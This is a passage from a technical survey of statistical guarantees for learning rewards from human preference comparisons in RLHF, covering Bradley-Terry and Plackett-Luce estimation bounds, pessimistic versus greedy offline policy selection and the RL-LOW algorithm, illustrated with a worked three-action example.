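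Both exponents may be larger than necessary, because the product LB often overstates how far rewards can differ. The analysis of Zhan and colleagues uses the actual range of rewards, r_max, and has a factor of about exp(2r_max), but adds some logarithmic terms. In the three-action example, L is 1 and the length of θ* is 1.28, so 2LB is at least 2.56 and 1/γ² is at least 226. The rewards only range from 0 to 1, and a learner given this range could use a factor of 26 instead.

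The bound is also loose because the proof assumes that the noise in any label can be as large as 1. When one action nearly always wins, the labels are nearly always the same. Their variance is p(1 − p), the same quantity that makes the curvature small. The large-sample theory in Theorem 4.3 of Zhu and colleagues takes this into account. For long logs, the covariance of θ̂ is approximately the inverse of the Hessian at θ*, divided by n. The expected squared error in the Σ norm is therefore at most about d/(γn), which has one factor of 1/γ instead of two.

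For a fixed log, no unbiased estimator can avoid the remaining factor when the logged pairs have large reward gaps, because the labels from such comparisons measure the difference imprecisely. The factor depends on the gap between the two actions in each pair, which can be much smaller than the range of all rewards. If rewards ranged over 10 units but labelers only compared actions within 1 unit of each other, every pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) at θ* would be at least about 0.197, and the large-sample error would contain no exponentially large factor. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), which studies neural networks as reward models, similarly advises comparing pairs that are fairly close in reward, because the log-odds diverge otherwise.

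Work since 2024 has reduced the exponential factor in several ways. For logistic bandits, where a learner chooses actions and sees yes-or-no outcomes, *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (2024) builds a confidence set from all the weights whose log-likelihood is close enough to the maximum. The set is narrow where the loss curves sharply and wide where it is flat. Lemma 3.1 instead uses the lowest curvature that any entry could have as the bound for every entry.

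Another approach is to add ratings to the comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) bounds the squared error of a method that trains a policy directly on both. The bound is proportional to the smaller of e^R·R² and R² + V, where R is the reward range and V reflects the noise in the ratings. The first expression already has only one exponential factor where Lemma 3.1 has two, and the second has none, so ratings help most when the range is large and the ratings aren't too noisy. However, the bound in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) still has the old factor, (exp(2R) + exp(−2R) + 2)², which is 1/γ² for a largest difference of 2R.

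A learner that can choose its comparisons avoids the exponential factor. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, refuting earlier researchers' conjecture that it might be impossible. They explain that the factor arises because the error in an estimated reward is roughly the error in the estimated win probability divided by the slope of the logistic function. That slope is close to zero if every new response is compared with one from a weak reference model and nearly always wins.

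Their algorithm therefore works in stages and takes each stage's opponents from the policy produced by the previous stage, so the opponents improve along with the policy. This helps because, by a lemma, if a response is at most 1 unit better than its opponent, its reward falls short of the best response's by at most 20·R_max times the corresponding loss in win probability. The number of comparisons needed then grows polynomially with the reward range. An offline learner cannot replace weak opponents, so it benefits only if the log happens to pair good actions with each other.

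### Rankings of more than two actions

Labelers often rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT. The Plackett-Luce model, the standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best of the K actions, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(reward), then picks the best of those that remain in the same way, and so on.

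In the three-action example, A comes first with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰ + e^0.8) = 0.457. C then ranks above B with probability 0.690, so the ranking A, C, B has probability 0.457 × 0.690 = 0.315. The full maximum likelihood estimate maximizes the product of these probabilities over all the rankings in the log.

InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to them. This estimate also converges to the right weights, because under the Plackett-Luce model any two actions in a ranking obey the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. But splitting ignores the connections between the pairs, which *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes as discarding the joint structure of the ranking. If a ranking puts A above C and C above B, it must also put A above B, but the split likelihood treats the three results as independent. In the example, it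 gives a total probability of 20% to circular results that no ranking can produce.

Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimators are approximately normal for long logs and that the full likelihood has the lower variance. The reason is general. Maximum likelihood reaches the smallest variance that the information in the data allows, while an estimator that maximises the wrong likelihood can at best equal it. (The information matrix printed in their theorem counts each pair twice, so its entries should be halved.)

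The difference is modest in a case that can be worked out by hand, where all K actions have equal rewards and each has its own feature. The corrected formulas give a variance proportional to (K − 1)/(K − H) for the full likelihood, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, and to 4(K + 1)/(3K) for the split estimator. The split estimator needs 6% more rankings for the same precision at K = 4, and 14% more at K = 9. By the same calculation, a ranking of nine actions gives about as much information as 12 independent comparisons of random pairs, although it yields 36 pairs. Treating these pairs as independent therefore makes the standard errors much too small.

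The bounds for finite logs don't yet reflect this. For the full likelihood, Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error grows as K², so it is 81 times larger at K = 9 than it would be without that factor. Their bound for the split version doesn't depend on K. Taken literally, the bounds imply that splitting is better and that longer rankings don't help. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose analysis, and the large-sample variances support that explanation. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, also point out that several earlier guarantees fail to improve, or even get worse, as rankings lengthen. Their own guarantee improves with the number of options, but it applies to a learner that chooses what to show the labelers.

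Longer lists help much less if the labeler reports only the winner. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) proves that a learner that sees only winners can't achieve a faster rate with larger sets than with pairs. In the equal-reward case above, naming the best of nine actions gives as much information as 1.8 pairwise comparisons. People also find long lists hard to rank, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of no more than seven options.

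Someone who has not yet collected the log can choose which sets of items to compare. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) selects the K-item sets that maximise the determinant of the information matrix, a classical criterion for designing experiments. Because the number of possible sets is enormous, the algorithm examines a random sample of them at each step.

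### A bound with explicit constants

The unspecified constant c makes Lemma 3.1 hard to use on a real log. Another group, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, removed it. For a linear reward, and with λ set to zero, their bound is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (1/ζ) √( (d + 2√(d log(2/η)) + 2 log(2/η)) / n )

where ζ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the logged pairs and the permitted weights. The bound requires the smallest eigenvalue of Σ to be positive, which means that the log covers every direction at least a little.

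In the linear case, this bound improves on Lemma 3.1 mainly by giving explicit constants and using only logged pairs to compute the slope. The paper presents it as tighter because the lemma's λB² term doesn't vanish as the log grows, which is true for a fixed λ above zero. But Zhu and colleagues already allow λ = 0 whenever Σ is invertible, and the new bound needs the same condition. The new bound is still proportional to 1/ζ, so it has the same kind of exponential dependence.

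The gain is larger for nonlinear rewards. Zhu and colleagues' bound for this case does not go to zero as the amount of data grows, and they left finding one that does as an open problem. Chen and colleagues prove such a bound under additional conditions on the smoothness of the reward and the size of the weights.

With the constants known, we can test the linear bound on the three-action example. Setting B to 1.28, the true length of θ*, gives 1/ζ = 5.9. For 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.72, while the actual error in the same norm is 0.094. The bound requires about 510,000 comparisons in the same proportions to guarantee an error below 0.1 in the second weight, whereas the large-sample formula requires about 18,000. The proof is therefore better evidence of how the error scales than of how many comparisons are needed.

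### Doing without a choice model

All of these results assume that labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model or another known link. Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, drop the assumption and look for every reward function that roughly agrees with the labels. For each entry in the log, they require that

(estimated reward of the loser) − (estimated reward of the winner) ≤ ε

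where ε is a tolerance that the user sets. With linear rewards, each requirement is a linear inequality in the weights. The solutions form a region with flat sides, and a linear program can search it efficiently.

The method discards how often each action won. In the three-action log, A beat B 658 times and lost 242 times, but these results produce only two distinct inequalities, which keep the first weight between −ε and ε. The second weight has the same limits, so the solutions form a square centred on zero. Some weights in the square make A best, some make B best and some make C best. A log in which A won 451 times and lost 449 times would give the same square. With ε = 0, only the zero vector remains.

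The approach is better suited to consistent raters. Kim and colleagues tested it on multi-step tasks with a simulated rater who always preferred the trajectory with the higher total reward, and its error fell faster than that of a pessimistic method based on the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Such a rater violates the Bradley-Terry model, so the test favours a method that doesn't assume it.

The accompanying theorem is also weaker than a bound on the estimation error. It bounds the probability that, in a new comparison, the loser's estimated reward exceeds the winner's by ε or more. The bound is √(log(1/η)/(2n)). If the estimated reward is zero for every action, this probability is zero for any positive ε, but the estimate gives no basis for choosing between actions. The theorem also appears to be too strong as stated, because the bound has no term for the number of unknown rewards. Such guarantees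 normally need one when the same data are used to select the reward function. If the log covers only a few of the possible actions, the inequalities don't constrain the rewards of the others, and some solutions will predict new labels badly.

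## Proofs about turning the estimate into a policy

In the three-action example, the maximum likelihood estimate ranks C (1.10) above A (1.00), so the greedy policy takes C and loses 0.2. This would happen in about a fifth of logs with the same pairs.

Few comparisons involve C, so its estimate has a larger standard error than A's. Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate gives lower bounds of 0.85 for A and 0.64 for C. A learner that chooses the action with the higher lower bound therefore takes A, and would take C in only about 2% of such logs.

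Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why a greedy policy makes the same mistake with logged scores. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate of the chosen action tends to be too high, because the learner picks the action with the highest estimate. They call this "spurious correlation", since the policy and the errors depend on the same data. Suppose an action's true reward is 1.0 below the best action's, and the data contain only one score for it, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Even if the learner knows the best action's reward exactly, the worse action will look better 16% of the time.

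### The pessimistic algorithm

Zhu and colleagues extend the lower-bound rule to any linear features. Their algorithm starts from the estimate θ̂ and keeps every permitted weight vector θ that satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ‖_M ≤ f, where M = Σ + λI

Here f is the error bound from Lemma 3.1, so this confidence set contains θ* with probability at least 1 − η. The set is the part of an ellipsoid around θ̂ that lies within the permitted weights. It is narrow in directions the log covers well and long in the others.

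The algorithm then works out how badly each policy could do. Let φ̄(π) be the average feature vector of the actions that policy π takes, averaged over the states it will encounter. The pessimistic value of π is its lowest average reward under any θ in the set, measured relative to a fixed reference vector v:

Ĵ(π) = min over θ of ⟨θ, φ̄(π) − v⟩

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the minimum over the whole ellipsoid is

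Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, φ̄(π) − v⟩ − f · ‖φ̄(π) − v‖_M⁻¹

The first term is the estimated value and the second is a penalty for uncertainty. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest Ĵ.

In the three-action example, let v be B's feature vector, (0, 0), and set λ to zero. Since Σ has diagonal entries 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is f/√0.9 = 1.05f for A and f/√0.1 = 3.16f for C. The pessimistic values are 1.00 − 1.05f for A, 1.10 − 3.16f for C and 0 for B. A has the highest value if f is between about 0.05 and 0.95.

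The two-standard-error rule corresponds to f ≈ 0.14, while the explicit bound from the previous section gives f = 0.72. The algorithm returns A with either value. But with half as many comparisons and the same win rates, the explicit bound would be 1.02 and A's pessimistic value would be −0.07. The algorithm would then return B, which has no penalty because it is the reference, even though B is the worst of the three. A loose bound can therefore make the algorithm choose a worse option.

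The penalty applies to the average feature vector, so uncertainty that cancels across states adds nothing to it. But the algorithm can't choose the action in each state separately, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Allowing randomised policies makes the search a concave maximisation, which standard solvers can handle if there are few enough states and actions to list. The search is harder for other reward models. Zhan and colleagues, who build the confidence set directly from the likelihood and allow nonlinear rewards, describe the corresponding step as computationally hard in general.

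### Coverage of one policy is enough

Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues bounds the suboptimality of the pessimistic policy. With probability at least 1 − η,

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ c √( (d + log(1/η)) / (γ² n) + λB² ) · ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_M⁻¹

The square root and its constant are Lemma 3.1's bound on the estimation error. The last factor measures how well the log covers the best policy π*, relative to the reference. If a share m of the comparisons in the example were between the best action and B, this factor would be 1/√m, so the full bound depends on mn, the number of those comparisons.

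No other policy appears in the bound, and the proof shows why. Write J(π) for the true average reward of π minus the constant ⟨θ*, v⟩. The suboptimality is then the sum of three differences:

[J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The second term is at most zero because π̂ maximises Ĵ. The third is at most zero whenever θ* is in the confidence set, because Ĵ is a minimum over that set. That leaves the first term, which is at most 2f times the coverage factor because θ* and the least favourable weights are each within f of θ̂. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that a learner that maximises lower bounds loses value only by underestimating the best policy.

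For the greedy policy, the third difference is the overestimate of whichever action the learner chose. Bounding it requires good coverage of every action that might look best. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares the two guarantees using the probability that the logging policy takes an action. The guarantee for pessimism contains the average of 1/probability for the best action, while the guarantee for the greedy policy contains the average of the largest 1/probability among the candidate actions. In the three-action log, A makes up 45% of the actions and C makes up 5%, so these averages would be about 2.2 for pessimism and 20 for the greedy policy.

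How much this matters depends on how lopsided the log is. In the example, the explicit bound guarantees the pessimistic policy a loss below 0.2 after about 57,000 comparisons, and the greedy policy after about 143,000. If only one comparison in 10,000 involved C, the numbers would be about 52,000 and 129 million. (At 1,000 comparisons, the pessimistic guarantee is a loss of at most 1.5, which is useless because no action loses more than 1.0.)

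To cover the best policy, the log only has to cover the direction φ̄(π*) − v. Comparisons between other actions can do that, so the log need not contain the best policy's own actions. Zhu and colleagues also note that any other policy can replace π* on both sides of the bound. So if the log covers the best policy badly but a decent one well, the learner is still guaranteed to do almost as well as the decent one.

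### Why comparisons need a reference

Pessimistic methods that learn from scores have no counterpart to v. Comparisons within a state measure only differences in reward, so the uncertainty about a single action's reward can be unbounded even when the logged data establish which action is better.

Zhu and colleagues show this with the two actions mentioned earlier, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has the feature difference (0, 1), so Σ has a 1 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. Without a reference, the penalty for the first action is f times

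‖(1, 1)‖_M⁻¹ = √( 1/λ + 1/(1 + λ) )

which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, this factor grows as √n and cancels the improvement in f, so the bound never falls. Setting v to the second action's features leaves (0, 1), and the factor becomes 1/√(1 + λ), which is at most 1.

Without v, the algorithm in this example would rank the actions almost exactly as the greedy policy does, with no useful guarantee. Both actions would get nearly the same very large penalty, and the difference between the penalties would vanish as λ shrinks, so the penalties wouldn't make the algorithm too cautious.

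Having scores for both actions would avoid the difficulty. If each action received half of the scores, the corresponding factor would be √2 for both, with no reference and λ = 0.

Zhu and colleagues write that subtracting a constant vector v from the features doesn't change the induced policy. This is true for any fixed weights, because every policy's value shifts by the same amount, but not for the pessimistic policy, because v also changes the penalties. Setting v to A's features in the three-action example gives pessimistic values of 0 for A, 0.10 − 3.33f for C and −1.00 − 1.05f for B. The algorithm then returns A for every f above 0.03, including the values at which it previously returned B, so v in effect sets the default choice when the evidence is weak.

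The theorem holds for any v that the learner fixes without looking at the labels, but the size of the bound depends on how well the log connects v to the best policy, which the learner doesn't know. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the log. Zhan and colleagues subtract the average reward of a reference distribution for the same reason, and recommend using the distribution that produced one side of the logged pairs.

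### A log that defeats the greedy policy

Zhu and colleagues' main evidence against the greedy policy is their Theorem 3.9. They state that, for some problem with four actions and some sampling distribution, the greedy policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n > 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss falls as 1/√n. The true weights in their example are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Action | Feature vector | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
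|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |

Every entry in the log compares a₁ with a₂, except one that compares a₂ with a₃. The best action, a₄, never appears. The log still covers its advantage over a₃ very well, because a₄ differs from a₃ in its features exactly as a₁ differs from a₂.

The estimate of the first weight depends on the single comparison of a₂ with a₃. Although a₂ is worse by 1.0, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. If it does, the likelihood keeps increasing with the first weight, and only the limit on the length of θ keeps the estimate finite. The estimated first weight is then positive, which gives a₁ a higher estimated reward than a₄ and a₂ a higher one than a₃, so the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1.0.

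The published proof also requires the second weight to be below 0.5, which has probability at least one half when n > 500. This gives an expected loss of at least 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13, but only for those n. The condition on the second weight is unnecessary, because the two rankings in the previous paragraph hold whatever that weight is. In short logs, the limit on the length of θ can push the first weight below zero after a₂ has won, but the probability of this is at most about 2%. The greedy policy's expected loss is therefore at least 0.26 for every n > 1, which is stronger than the theorem.

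However, the sampling distribution in this proof changes with n. The share of the log that compares a₂ with a₃ is 1/n, so a longer log contains no more information about the first weight. The wording of the theorem suggests that a single distribution makes the greedy policy fail however much data is collected, but the proof doesn't establish that. If 1% of the comparisons were always between a₂ and a₃, a log of 10,000 would contain about 100 of them. The chance that a₂ wins at least half of 100 is below one in 100,000, and it falls exponentially as the log grows.

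The theorem therefore shows that good coverage of the best policy can't guarantee a small loss for the greedy policy at any log length, because some log of that length has the coverage and the greedy policy still has a large loss on it. This matters to someone who holds one log and doesn't know whether it contains a badly covered action. The theorem is much less informative about what happens as more data of the same kind arrives, and it doesn't show that the greedy policy fails to converge on a given problem with fixed proportions.

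The pessimistic half of the theorem depends on v. The proof uses v = (0, 0, 0), which is also a₃'s feature vector. This makes the coverage factor √(n/(n − 1)), or nearly 1. With a₁ or a₂ as the reference, the factor is at least √n and the bound doesn't shrink. The rule of thumb would select a₂, because it is in every comparison. A single comparison isn't enough to conclude with any confidence that a₃ is better than a₂, so the algorithm would then always return a₁ or a₂ and lose at least 1.0. The greedy policy returns a₁ or a₂ in only 27% of logs.

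Reversing the sign of the first weight shows the same dependence. The rewards of a₁ and a₂ become 1.1 and 1.0, and those of a₃ and a₄ stay the same. With a₃ as the reference, the pessimistic algorithm would still return a₃ or a₄, and would lose at least 1.0 at every n. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.2, because the log now connects the best action to the reference by only a single comparison. But the separation between the two methods depends on the reference being on the same side of that comparison as the best action.

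### The best possible rate

Theorem 3.10 shows that no method can do much better than the pessimistic one across all problems with a given level of coverage. It considers the problems for which Σ is invertible and the coverage factor, with v = 0, is at most Λ. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and a long enough log, there are features for which every method loses at least

c Λ √(d/n)

on some problem in the class, where c is again an unspecified constant.

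The proof repeats the difficulty with A and C in d/3 states, each with three actions. In every state, most logged comparisons are between the second and third actions, and only a share 2/Λ² are between the first and third. The first action is either better or worse than the second by a small amount Δ, which gives 2^(d/3) possible problems across the states. When Δ is proportional to Λ√(d/n), there are too few comparisons involving the first action to reliably tell which case holds, so any method picks the wrong action in a constant fraction of the states.

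The lower bound matches the rate in Theorem 3.2 in its dependence on d, n and Λ, and Zhu and colleagues describe pessimism as optimal up to constant factors. But the lower bound doesn't contain 1/γ. All the rewards in the construction are close to zero, where 1/γ is about 4, so the proof doesn't show whether the exponential dependence on the reward range is necessary. The proof also covers only v = 0. The lower-bound theorem assumes that n is at least of order dΛ², but its proof works only if Δ is below 1/(6d), which requires n to be at least of order d³Λ².

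### The same method with scores

Most of the argument for pessimism also applies when the data are logged scores instead of comparisons. Jin and colleagues fit the weights by regression and subtract a penalty proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) from each action's estimated reward, where φ is the action's feature vector and Λ is the sum of the outer products of the logged feature vectors plus a multiple of the identity matrix. Their method handles tasks with many steps, but with one step it solves the same problem as Zhu's.

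| | Comparisons | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix that measures coverage | Feature differences | Feature vectors |
| Estimation error | Proportional to (1/γ)√(d/n) | Proportional to τ√(d/n) |
| What the penalty applies to | Average features minus v | Features of each action |
| What the log must cover | Best policy relative to v | Best policy |

In the table, τ is the standard deviation of the noise in the scores, and the rate for scores is for a single regression. Jin and colleagues' multi-step theorem depends more strongly on d, though they say sample splitting can improve this. Because their penalty applies to each action in each state, the learner can choose an action separately in each state, but it loses the cancellation across states. Li and colleagues use confidence sets of several shapes around the regression estimate, including the same kind of ellipsoid as in Zhu's algorithm.

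The lower bounds also have the same form. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) considers logs of T scores in which the best policy's action has probability at least C* in every state. Every method then loses at least 0.12√(N/(C*T)) on some problem, where N measures the policy set's complexity. A low C* has the same effect as a high Λ in Zhu's bound.

### The case against pessimism

Pessimism penalises a rarely logged action whether or not it is good. Suppose C's true reward in the three-action example were 1.2 instead of 0.8, making C the best action. The two-standard-error rule would still choose A in about 70% of logs, while the greedy policy would choose A in about 20%. If both values of C's reward were equally likely, the greedy policy would lose 0.04 on average and the two-standard-error rule would lose 0.07.

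*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection precise for logged scores with a finite set of unrelated actions. With the number of scores for each action fixed, the paper compares three rules: choosing the action with the highest estimate, the highest lower bound or the highest upper bound. All three have nearly the best possible worst-case loss. This loss depends mainly on the action with the fewest scores, and no rule can avoid that.

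This result is compatible with the claim that pessimism is optimal, because the two concern different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues include problems in which the log covers the best action poorly. Zhu and colleagues limit their lower bound to problems in which the log covers the best policy adequately, and these are the problems on which pessimism does well.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable loss on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem on which another rule that is nearly optimal in the worst case does better, by a factor that grows without limit as the log gets longer. If the log contains many scores for bad actions and few for good ones, the optimistic rule finds a good action and the pessimistic rule doesn't.

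They defend pessimism by arguing that such logs should be uncommon. The pessimistic rule does well if the log covers any one good action, while the optimistic rule needs good coverage of all the actions that are worse than some good one. They compare the rules' bounds when a random subset of the actions has plenty of scores. With two actions, one well covered, each rule has the better bound half the time, but with ten actions, five well covered, pessimism has the better bound in at least 99.6% of cases. The same argument applies against the greedy rule. Their simulations show a similar pattern in the actual losses.

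They also show that pessimism's loss is never much larger than the error a learner would make in estimating the best action's reward if it already knew which action was best. The greedy and optimistic rules have no such guarantee. Pessimism's guarantee is a good reason to use it on a log from a competent source, such as a language model whose responses are mostly reasonable, but a weaker reason when people collected the log to test unusual actions. With comparison data, the pairings also matter, because a good action may appear often but only against opponents that have little connection to the reference.

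More caution doesn't help when the true reward isn't linear in the features. As the log grows, the confidence set shrinks around the wrong weights, so the penalty disappears too. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this problem from poor coverage, which only makes the policy too conservative.

Another response to uncertainty is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best action under the true weights. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* describes a case where this leads to a different choice from maximising the lower bound. An advantage for comparisons is that it needs no reference, because regret depends only on differences between policies. But it gives no protection in the three-action example. The largest possible regret is 0.10 + 3.33f for A and, if f isn't very small, −0.10 + 3.33f for C. The learner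 would therefore choose C, as the greedy policy does, unless it was allowed to randomise.

### When the greedy policy is enough

If the log covers every relevant direction well, the greedy policy's guarantee is about as good as the pessimistic policy's, and the greedy policy doesn't require choosing v or searching over policies. Two recent papers study weaker conditions.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, assumes that a fixed reference policy generated both actions in every comparison and that the learner chooses only among actions this policy can produce. If every reward function under consideration also has a single best action in each state, ahead of the rest by at least a fixed gap, the expected loss of the greedy choice falls exponentially with n. The constant in the exponent depends on the reference policy, so the loss can still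 fall very slowly when some actions are rarely sampled. This is consistent with the four-action example, where the sampling distribution changes with n.

The gap condition is much more restrictive than it looks, because it applies to every candidate reward and not just the true one. Suppose the permitted weights form a ball, as in Zhu's analysis. If two weight vectors in the ball give different best actions in some state, then some vector between them makes two actions tie for best, and the condition fails. The condition can therefore hold only if all the permitted weights give the same best action in every state, in which case there is nothing to learn. Kang acknowledges that the linear model in the paper's own simulation violates the condition, since it allows all the weights to be zero. The theorem is more useful for a finite list of candidate rewards, each with a clear best action in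 every state.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a penalty to the objective for moving away from the reference policy. Every policy that could be optimal then gives each action a probability within a fixed factor of the reference policy's, so a log that covers the reference policy covers all of them. The greedy policy needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the optimum, the same order that earlier work achieved with pessimism. This number grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, so the result doesn't extend to maximizing reward without a penalty.

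## Proofs about logs in which one action is clearly best

The bound on the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. Chen and Tan prove that the loss of RL-LOW (reinforcement learning with locally optimal weights), an algorithm that uses no pessimism, eventually falls exponentially in n on any one problem where the best action in every state is ahead of the others by a fixed gap. They also prove that, for a large class of problems, no method can improve the exponent by more than a constant factor.

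### Worst-case rates and rates for one problem

Suppose the three-action log keeps growing in the same proportions, with nine comparisons of A with B for every one of C with B. After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated difference between A and C is about 7.2/√n, which shrinks slowly. But the learner loses nothing as long as it ranks A above C. It gets the order wrong only if the error exceeds the gap of 0.2, and the probability of such a large error falls exponentially with n.

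| Comparisons | Chance of ranking C above A | Expected loss | Largest expected loss if C's reward could be anything below A's | Gap at which that happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19% | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| 4,000 | 4% | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.0006 | 0.013 | 0.06 |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.04 |

These figures use the normal approximation. A worst-case guarantee has to cover the values in the fourth column, which shrink as 1/√n. The worst gap is always a little smaller than the standard error, because mistakes lose less reward at smaller gaps and are rarer at larger ones. The worst gap therefore shrinks as the log grows, so the worst problem changes with the size of the log. The example's gap of 0.2 is close to the worst for a log of 1,000.

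For scores, *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) had already reported that the best rate is exponential when the reward distributions are fixed and 1/√n when the bound must hold for all distributions at once.

The fast rate depends on the learner's goal. Kang contrasts finding the best response with recovering a randomised policy that balances reward against closeness to a reference policy. Even a small error in the weights changes the probabilities in such a policy, and the existing error bounds for it shrink only as 1/n.

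### How RL-LOW works

RL-LOW needs a known number R such that every true reward lies between −R and R. This is a weaker assumption than the one Zhu and colleagues make, since they limit the lengths of the feature vectors and of θ* separately. The algorithm then has five steps:

1. For each pair j that appears in the log, compute its share Nⱼ of all the comparisons and the win rate of its first action.
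2. Clip the win rate to the range from 1/(1 + exp(2R)) to exp(2R)/(1 + exp(2R)). The true probability must lie in this range because two rewards differ by at most 2R. Without clipping, an action that won every comparison would have infinite log-odds.
3. Convert the clipped win rate into log-odds, gⱼ.
4. For two actions a and a′ in state s, write their feature difference as a combination of logged differences, φ(s,a) − φ(s,a′) = Σⱼ uⱼδⱼ. If several combinations work, use the one with the smallest value of Σⱼ uⱼ²/Nⱼ.
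5. Estimate the reward difference as Σⱼ uⱼgⱼ, and choose the action that is at least as good as every other by these estimates.

The span condition guarantees that step 4 has a solution. The sum in that step stands in for the variance of the estimate, because log-odds from nNⱼ comparisons have a variance roughly proportional to 1/Nⱼ. Chen and Tan call the resulting uⱼ "locally optimal weights" because each pair of actions gets its own set. (They are unrelated to the reward weights θ.)

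In the three-action example, the win rates are 0.731 for A against B and 0.75 for C against B. With R = 1, the permitted range is 0.119 to 0.881, so clipping changes neither. The difference between A and C is (1, −1), and the only weights that produce it from the logged differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1 and −1. The estimated reward difference between A and C is therefore 1.00 − 1.10 = −0.10, so RL-LOW picks C, as does the greedy policy.

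If the log were split equally among comparisons of A with B, C with B, and A with C, the learner could compare A with C directly or through B. Step 4 would put a weight of 2/3 on the comparisons of A with C, 1/3 on those of A with B, and −1/3 on those of C with B.

### One weighted regression

RL-LOW appears to solve a separate problem for every pair of actions, but a formula in Chen and Tan's appendix shows that one regression is enough. Let θ̃ be the weight vector that minimises

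Σⱼ Nⱼ (gⱼ − ⟨θ, δⱼ⟩)²

This is weighted least squares on the observed log-odds, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. The estimate in step 5 is then ⟨θ̃, φ(s,a) − φ(s,a′)⟩ for every pair of actions. The estimated difference between A and B plus the one between B and C therefore equals the one between A and C. This rules out cycles in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, so some action always has the highest estimated reward.

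The algorithm also takes little computation because it uses regression. Building and inverting the d × d matrix takes on the order of nd² + d³ operations, as in ordinary linear regression. Scoring every action in every state adds d operations per state-action pair, but a learner that scores actions only in the states it encounters can skip most of these. Maximum likelihood requires an iterative search for the weights, and the pessimistic algorithm requires a further search over policies.

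RL-LOW weights pairs by Nⱼ alone, which is optimal only if all the pairs are about equally noisy. The variance of the log-odds is about 1/(nNⱼp(1−p)), which is much larger when p is near 0 or 1, and the weights leave out the factor p(1−p). For example, if the log has equal shares of all three pairs, and A beats B by 5.0 and C beats B by 4.8, the comparisons with B are nearly useless for ranking A against C. RL-LOW still gives each of them a weight of 1/3. By the large-sample formula, its estimate has a variance of about 97/n, compared with 12/n for maximum likelihood.

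### The hardness of a problem

For each suboptimal action a in state s, let q(s,a) be the smallest value of Σⱼ uⱼ²/Nⱼ that step 4 can reach when it compares a with the best action. Chen and Tan use this quantity as a proxy for the variance. They define the hardness of the problem as the largest ratio of the proxy to the squared gap:

H = max over s and a of q(s,a) / gap(s,a)²

The proxy is the squared length of the feature difference in the Σ⁻¹ norm. This equals the square of the coverage factor in Zhu's bound when the reference v is the suboptimal action's feature vector. H therefore combines how well the log covers a difference with how small that difference is.

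In the three-action example, the proxy for C is 1/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 11.1, and dividing by the squared gap, 0.2², gives 278. For B, the proxy is 1/0.9 and the gap is 1.0, so the ratio is only 1.1. H is the larger of the two ratios, 278. Splitting the same 1,000 comparisons evenly between the two pairs would lower C's proxy to 4, H to 100, and the chance of choosing C from 19% to 8%. Splitting them evenly among all three pairs would lower H to 50 and the chance of choosing C to under 2%.

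The exponent depends on n/H, which is 3.6 for the actual log. This value is too small for an exponential guarantee to rule out C.

### The upper bound

Chen and Tan's main theorem states that for every problem that meets the span condition, and for all sufficiently large n,

E[SubOpt] ≤ exp(−n / (C·H))

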